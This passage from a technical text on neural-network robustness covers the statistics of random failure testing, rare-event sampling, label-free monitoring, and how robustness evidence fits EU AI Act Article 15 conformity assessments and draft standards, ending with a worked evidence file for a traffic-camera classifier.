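*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist whose items include adaptive attacks and a diverse set of methods. The number of test images also affects how precise the results are. The 2026 paper ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, and at that sample size a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

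### How much a clean random test proves

A random test estimates how often random changes to a system's inputs will cause an error. Before starting, the tester fixes the source of the inputs, the distribution of the changes, the number of trials n and the confidence level. In each trial, the tester draws a new input and a new change, runs the system on the changed input and records whether the answer is wrong.

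Suppose the true failure probability is p. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the exact limit is 0.0998%, or about one failure in 1,000. A limit of one in a million requires about three million trials. At 99.9% confidence, the rule becomes 6.9/n, which gives 0.23% for 3,000 trials.

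The trials have to be independent. Altered copies of the same picture tend to fail together, so testing 30 copies of each of 100 pictures does not count as 3,000 independent trials. Testing 3,000 altered copies of one picture gives a limit that is valid only for that picture.

A tester also can't repeat the test until the system passes. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

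A good system can fail this test by chance. If its true failure probability is 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, it has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The tester can instead plan about 6,300 trials and allow up to two failures, which supports the same limit and raises the system's chance of passing to 87%.

### Sampling rarer failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the specification demands a failure probability of one in a billion. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For a single picture, it works like this:

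1. Draw 10,000 random changes. For each, calculate the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The system errs when this difference reaches zero.
2. Keep the 1,000 changes that come closest to causing an error, and record the lowest difference among them as the new level.
3. Copy these changes at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy through many small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the level.
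4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If six stages each keep 10% of the changes, and 40% of the changes in a final stage cause an error, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. When no error exists, the level never reaches zero, so the software stops once the running estimate falls below a preset minimum.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 safety properties of a small collision-detection network. Exact verification had shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, and even with 10 billion samples it found no failure for eight of them.

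Any failure that splitting finds is real, but a result of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures, because the random steps may never reach a small, isolated region of errors. The 3/n rule doesn't apply either, because the copies are not independent. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns a related method into a pass-or-fail test against a critical failure probability, with theoretical guarantees that hold for a finite sample.

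An attack can also guide sampling. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, draw more samples near the errors that an attack finds, then weight each sample to correct for the uneven sampling. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle images as large as ImageNet's.

### Why random tests cannot replace attacks

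The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how misleading a random test can be when there is an attacker. The cat picture has 3,072 values and lies 0.5 from the boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77, more than five times the distance to the boundary. Yet the probability that the noise causes an error is Φ(−0.5/0.05) = Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. At a million trials per second, a tester would wait about four billion years for the first failure.

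An attacker needs only one change of length 0.501. Better sampling doesn't help, because even a perfect estimate of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ measures only how likely noise is to cause an error. Webb and colleagues accept this limit. They write that when there is an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are, and that the errors may even have a probability of exactly zero under the chosen noise.

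### Systems that are themselves random

Croce and Hein adapt AutoAttack for systems that add noise at inference. They average each gradient over 20 draws of the noise, and in Square Attack they keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB because its altered pictures lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. They then run the system five times on the altered pictures and report the mean and standard deviation. All nine of their results for randomised defences were below the developers' figures, seven by more than 10 points.

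The spread between repeated runs on the same pictures covers only part of the uncertainty in a score. ME-Net, a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the picture, scored 26.3%, compared with a reported 52.8%. The standard deviation was 0.85 points over five runs, all on the same 1,000 pictures. A different sample of 1,000 could easily shift the score by 2.7 points either way, so a report should give both the standard deviation and this sampling margin.

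The tester should save the seeds, the starting numbers that determine each sequence of random draws, so that another laboratory can reproduce a failure exactly. The final score should come from seeds that the attack did not use, unless the deployed system uses fixed noise. In that case the attack should target that noise, since an attacker may learn it through repeated queries.

For a smoothed model, the tester has to attack the vote and count abstentions separately. If attacks inside the certified radius change the winning class more often than the permitted error rate, the software has a fault in its sampling or radius calculation.

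### Checking live inputs without labels

After release, nobody knows the correct label for each new input, but the operator can still check whether the system gives consistent answers. The software runs an altered copy of the input through the same network and compares the two answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, used it to monitor networks that steer a vehicle along a lane. One of their checks mirrors the camera image, which should reverse the steering angle:

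disagreement = |angle for the original + angle for the mirrored copy|

Angles of 10° and −9° give a disagreement of 1°, while 10° and −2° give 8°. The vehicle steers using only the original angle. The monitor combines the scores of the last ten images so a single odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds the highest value from seven normal laps by more than 10%. The vehicle could then slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

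They tested the monitor on a small rover that followed a taped track on two circuits. The table gives the share of recordings with an alarm, first for circuit 1 and then for circuit 2:

| Situation | Mirrored copy | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Image corruption, rover leaves the track | 35%, 65% | 6%, 8% |
| Change in the surroundings, rover leaves the track | 44%, 56% | 22%, 0% |
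| Faulty network, rover leaves the track | 100%, 100% | 83%, 83% |
| Milder image corruption, rover stays on the track | 50%, 8% | 0%, 0% |
| Milder change in the surroundings, rover stays on the track | 22%, 44% | 0%, 11% |
| Milder network fault, rover stays on the track | 53%, 23% | 7%, 0% |

The monitor was very good at detecting badly trained networks but much worse at detecting bad conditions, partly because it had less time. The rover left the track within about five to seven seconds after a corruption began, while faulty networks drove for 20 to 40 seconds before leaving it. Detection also depended on the alteration used. In a driving simulator, the monitor detected 88% of failures from faulty networks by increasing the contrast, compared with 43% by mirroring the image. For bad weather in the simulator, another monitor that measures how unusual an image looks detected every failure,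 although it had done poorly on the rover.

False alarms will outnumber correct ones if failures are rare. Suppose one lap in 100 ends off the track, and the monitor detects 65% of those but also raises an alarm on 10% of normal laps. In 1,000 laps, it would raise an average of 6.5 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

Each check needs one more run of the network, so checking every input doubles the network's computation. On the rover's computer, every check took less than the 0.1 seconds available per image except the noisy copy, which took 0.169 seconds, probably because of inefficient code.

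Disagreement is a better guide to accuracy over many inputs than to any single answer. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, score each picture and its rotated or grey copy as follows:

score = √(confidence in the original × confidence in the copy) if the classes match, and 0 otherwise

Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give a score of 0.6. For each of six ImageNet networks, the average score had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy across the corrupted test sets of ImageNet-C. The method needs no labels, but it may not work for networks built to ignore rotation. Deng and colleagues did not test it on pictures from new geographic regions.

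An operator can therefore track the daily disagreement rate and compare it with a limit set at release. Suppose that before release, the model's predictions for the original and altered copies differed on 4% of held-out pictures. In a daily sample of 1,000 inputs, the operator should expect about 40 disagreements. Chance alone would produce 60 or more only about once in two years, so 60 is a reasonable limit. If the count reaches 60, people should label a sample of recent inputs to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

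Agreement across perturbed copies of an input does not show that the answer is right. *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (2022) points out that a network can keep the same prediction for inconsistent and mistaken reasons, especially when it has few labels to choose from. For example, a network may label every copy of a photograph of an unknown animal "cat" because no other label fits.

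Even if a network gives the same label to every noisy copy of an input that is tested, a small change to the input could still cause a harmful error. If 20 noisy copies all get the same label, up to 14% of such copies could still get a different one, at 95% confidence. A smoothing certificate applies only to the label chosen by a vote over noisy copies. A monitor keeps the original network's answer, so its noisy copies can justify an alarm but can't certify that answer.

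## Using the evidence in a conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment. A system is generally high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment or managing road traffic. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices, covered by the laws in Annex I. The assessor, often the supplier's own staff, checks the system and its documents against the Act's requirements.

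### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which would include fog or a dirty lens. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised people who try to change the system's outputs, and it names adversarial examples. Where appropriate, the supplier must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

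The Act treats resistance to a gradient attack as a matter of cybersecurity, while researchers call it robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to bring the legal and technical vocabularies closer together in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A supplier also has to translate between them when filing evidence, because corruption tests mainly support paragraph 4, and attack results and certificates mainly support paragraph 5.

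Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method, perturbation size or minimum score. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage. A system with excellent certificates can still fail to meet the article's requirements, because certificates help prevent attacks but don't detect them or guide the operator's response.

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. Article 13 requires them to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested and that users can expect.

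### Self-assessment and the new dates

For most Annex III systems, the supplier carries out the assessment alone. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their suppliers may carry out the assessment alone only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved.

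*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, biometrics | The supplier if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
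| Products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law names | 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards skip assessment by a notified body. Under the 2026 regulation, manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI keep this option only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 15. Until a standard or specification covers robustness, these manufacturers can't use the option, however good their evidence is.

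Under the regulation, a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A buyer should check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples, since ordinary security work on passwords and software updates does not protect against them.

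European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament last updated in October 2026, still lists 2028 as the year the Act should take full effect.

### European standards in preparation

A harmonised standard would give suppliers a presumption of conformity, but none for AI robustness is ready. Part 2 of prEN 18229, a series of draft European standards on trustworthy AI, was meant to cover robustness. Part 2 is now about transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, and robustness has moved to a new Part 5. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, work on Part 5 began on 4 August 2026, and the page lists no draft. DIN gives the same starting date for Part 4, on accuracy. The change to Part 2 is easy to miss because DIN still lists it under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although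 the summary below describes transparency.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. *prEN 18282* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is a full draft meant to support Article 15(5). Its clause on adversarial attacks and model evasion follows the Act's list, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for attacks. Another clause, on adversarial testing, covers how to identify the relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and how much to assume the attacker knows. The assumed level of knowledge can decide the result, as it did for the language-model defence PAT.

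The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, but it is less than a page long. That leaves little room for pass marks for different kinds of system, so the supplier will probably still have to choose and defend its own. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the supplier use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack.

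The standards bodies opened the draft for comment on 7 May 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it gives no presumption of conformity yet. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to make the drafting process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

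### ISO/IEC 24029

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is about the robustness of neural networks. An international standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it in its Official Journal, but suppliers can already use the series to organise their evidence.

Part 2, ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which include interval bounds and branch and bound. The supplier describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For a classifier, the requirement is usually a stability criterion, which requires the decision to stay the same for every input in a stated domain. The criterion must define the possible inputs and outputs as well as the property. Results for two networks are comparable only if the networks do the same task and the criteria have the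 same domain and objective.

Part 2 distinguishes local from global robustness. A local property concerns one test input, for example that a picture of a car is still labelled "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to write for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, than for an image classifier, whose inputs are pixel values that mean nothing individually.

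Part 3, ISO (2025), is a draft on statistical methods. National members have finished voting on it, but ISO still listed it as under development in June 2026. It assigns duties to each stage of a system's life:

| Stage | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and measures, set thresholds and justify them |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set new thresholds for newly found risks |
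| Verification and validation | Test each perturbation separately where possible, then meaningful combinations, against the thresholds |
| Deployment | Check whether new hardware or less precise arithmetic breaks a threshold (recommended) |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests, and record how the network and its surroundings have changed |
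| Retirement | Make a final assessment, to help whoever designs the replacement (recommended) |

Higher-risk systems need more frequent checks during operation. If a system keeps learning, the supplier has to test each update on both the old and the new data, which can show that performance has improved on one and worsened on the other.

The most useful rule is that a supplier must set the pass thresholds before the assessment. It may set them after measuring baseline performance in development, but not after running the robustness test.

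However, the draft's pass rule for drops in performance compares the measured drop with the threshold without accounting for sampling error. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points, and fog lowers a classifier's true accuracy by 5 points by turning correct answers into wrong ones. The classifier has a 12% chance of passing if it is tested on 100 pictures, and almost no chance if it is tested on 2,000. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of pictures and a confidence interval, even though the rule doesn't require them.

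The suggestion that low entropy, meaning confident predictions, indicates robustness is also weak. A network can be very confident in wrong answers, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed when they attacked a digit classifier.

The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness proposes measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, produced by one of three methods: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues), PGD, or techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. It does not mention adaptive attacks, restarts or the number of steps. The supplier of a network with catastrophic overfitting could follow the clause and report only the network's misleadingly high accuracy under FGSM. Evidence that merely follows this clause is too weak for a system that someone has a reason to attack.

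### The Spanish guide

Some national authorities have published their own advice. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, is a guide to robustness for companies in a trial of the AI Act. It is not legally binding.

One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false reports, makes new versions by changing 5% of the words at random, using a broad list of Spanish words, and studies how the system's output changes.

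The test takes little effort to run and would show whether a single keyword decides the outcome. But the steps don't set a pass mark or check that the altered report still means the same thing. Swapping "stolen" for "found" could make a true report false, in which case a changed answer would be correct. Random word changes also give little information about how well the system resists a person who rewrites a false report until it is accepted.

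AESIA wants suppliers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, as far as the state of the art allows. Global verification is rarely realistic for an image classifier, for the reason given in Part 2 of the ISO series. AESIA's guide also suggests extending local tests to as many inputs and variations as possible, which is more practical.

The guide's chapter on technical documentation includes a section of about a page on certifying a model's robustness. Since the guide has no legal force, following this section can't give a supplier a presumption of conformity. The guide also directs readers to prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but the later split has made that reference out of date.

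### General or sector-specific standards

The robustness standard for the AI Act is meant to apply across sectors. Tamponi and colleagues think this leaves too much unspecified, and propose layers of standards, each adding more context. They point out that the Commission asked the standards bodies for a range of technical options that suppliers could choose from according to the system's purpose, but the planned standards are not that detailed.

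Under the draft ISO rules, suppliers must base each threshold on the task, the domain and the use case. Two suppliers of the same road camera could therefore set the largest acceptable drop at 3 and 10 percentage points and both comply, so a buyer could not treat compliance as a sign of equal quality. A standard for road cameras could instead specify the kinds of fog and the largest acceptable drop.

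There are good reasons for general standards too. The flaws in an attack don't depend on whether the images show roads or lungs, so testing rules can be the same in every industry. A company that sells to several industries can keep one procedure, and general standards cover small industries that may never write their own. The European Union also argues in the 2026 regulation that the Act complements product laws without duplicating them, because it covers risks specific to AI, including poor robustness and attacks by third parties.

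The same regulation nevertheless moves towards sector-specific rules. It requires the Commission to request standards that help suppliers meet the AI Act and product laws together. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where a product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 15. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main procedure, and the machinery law will receive matching AI requirements by August 2028.

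A layered approach seems right, with general rules for how to test and sector rules for what to test and how much failure to allow. Its weakness is the time it takes, because the regulation calls for the joint standards to build on the published general ones. Work on the general robustness standard started only 16 months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

An AI safety component in an aircraft falls under civil aviation law rather than the AI Act's conformity assessment. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account without interfering with the existing authorities and procedures. An aircraft supplier therefore presents its robustness evidence to the aviation authorities, while a supplier of recruitment software assesses its own system against Article 15 of the Act.

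### An evidence file for one classifier

Suppose a supplier sells a classifier that labels motorway camera images as "clear", "queue" or "stopped vehicle" and can close a lane. The classifier falls under Annex III of the Act because it is a safety component in road traffic management, so the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure robustness and signed, dated test reports.

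The pictures are 64 × 64 pixels in colour, and the product uses randomised smoothing. Before testing, the supplier writes down three claims:

- Accuracy falls by less than 3 percentage points in fog with 100 metres of visibility, in low sun, and in both together.
- For at least 60% of test pictures, the smoothed model is right and no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 makes another class win the vote.
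- The system abstains on at most 3% of unaltered pictures.

The supplier then tests 2,000 pictures from weeks it did not use for training. The results here are invented. The last column shows which of three later changes would void each entry: retraining, compression (storing the weights with fewer digits or removing some weights), or a new σ.

| Part of the file | Entry | What it proves | Made void by |
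|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and perturbation sets | The three claims, dated before the tests | Nothing alone; it fixes what the results have to show | None of the three |
| Training record | Noise training at σ = 0.25, versions of the data and code, a digital fingerprint of the weights | Which network the results describe | Retraining, compression |
| Smoothing settings | σ = 0.25, 1,000 noisy copies per live answer, α = 0.001, version of the random number generator | Which voting procedure the results describe | New σ |
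| Unaltered pictures | 88.0% right, 10.0% wrong, 2.0% abstentions | An estimate for pictures from the same cameras and conditions | All three |
| Weather tests | Accuracy drops by 1.2 points in fog, 0.8 in low sun and 6.0 in both | Average performance in the conditions tested | All three |
| Adaptive attack on the vote, ℓ2 norm below 0.5 | 74.0% right, 17.5% wrong, 8.5% abstentions | An upper estimate of the share that stays right | All three |
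| Certificates, 100,000 noisy copies per picture | 65.0% right with a radius of at least 0.5 | For each of 1,300 pictures, that no smaller change makes another class win, with at most a 0.1% error rate per run | All three |
| Limits | No tests of stickers, rotated cameras or snow | Nothing; it tells the user where the evidence stops | None, but a change may add new limits |

The certificates support the second claim. With 2,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 65.0% runs from 62.9% to 67.1%, above the required 60%. On average, at most two of the 2,000 certification runs would give a false certificate, which is too few to affect the conclusion.

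The first claim fails because performance drops by 6 points when fog and low sun occur together. Testing each condition alone would not have revealed this. The supplier could retrain the network on pictures with both conditions, but would then have to repeat every test, including 200 million network runs for the certificates. It could instead narrow the claim and have a person take over when both conditions occur, since Article 15 allows organisational measures as well as technical ones. Raising the limit to 7 points after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

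The third claim holds, but the file should show the practical effect of a 2% abstention rate. If a camera sends one picture every ten seconds, the system would abstain about 173 times a day, and someone has to decide what the lane signals do each time. An attacker can cause more abstentions, even with perturbations inside the certified radius.

The stated limits also need to explain the certified radius. If a change is spread evenly over every value in the picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only about one brightness step per value. The certificate is therefore useful evidence of robustness to small digital changes, but hardly any evidence of robustness to a printed pattern on the roof of a van. For Article 15(5), the file still needs measures for detecting and responding to attacks, such as a monitor that compares the model's answers for altered copies of the same picture.

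### When the system changes

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a supplier needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance, or one that changes the system's intended purpose. A supplier can therefore avoid a new assessment for routine retraining by describing it in the original file, together with the tests that every new version must pass. The supplier still has to produce new test results and robustness certificates each time the weights change, because the old ones are no longer valid.

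Compression needs particular care because engineers often compress a finished network to fit it onto a small device. The certificates are based on the original network's votes, and the compressed network may vote differently.

Full recertification is not always necessary, though. If the two networks disagree on at most a share e of the noisy copies of a picture, the winning class's share of the vote falls by at most e. Suppose the original certificate put that share at 99% or more, which gives a radius of at least 0.58 at σ = 0.25. The supplier runs both networks on 1,400 fresh noisy copies and finds no disagreement. With 99.9% confidence, e is then below 0.5%, so the class keeps at least 98.5% of the vote and the radius is at least 0.54. This takes 2,800 network runs instead of 100,000. The error rates of the original certificate and the new test add up to at most 0.2% per picture.

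This method doesn't work for a new σ, because changing σ changes the distribution of the noisy copies. The supplier has to collect the votes again, usually with a retrained network.

Smaller changes may affect only part of the file. If the operator cuts the live vote from 1,000 copies to 500, the certificates remain valid because they concern the class that would win with unlimited copies, but the abstention rate and accuracy figures need new tests. A different camera requires new test pictures, although the old certificates remain true.

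AESIA and the draft Part 3 both warn about changes to the model that are easy to overlook. For example, software that prepares a network for new hardware can reorder calculations or round them differently. AESIA recommends keeping the testing and production environments identical. If they have to differ, the supplier should run the tests on the device customers will use.

A supplier that puts the first unit of a model on the market before the new dates can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Union does not say whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. A supplier might hesitate to fix a weakness in an old classifier, since a major redesign to make it more robust would bring the whole system under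 the Act.
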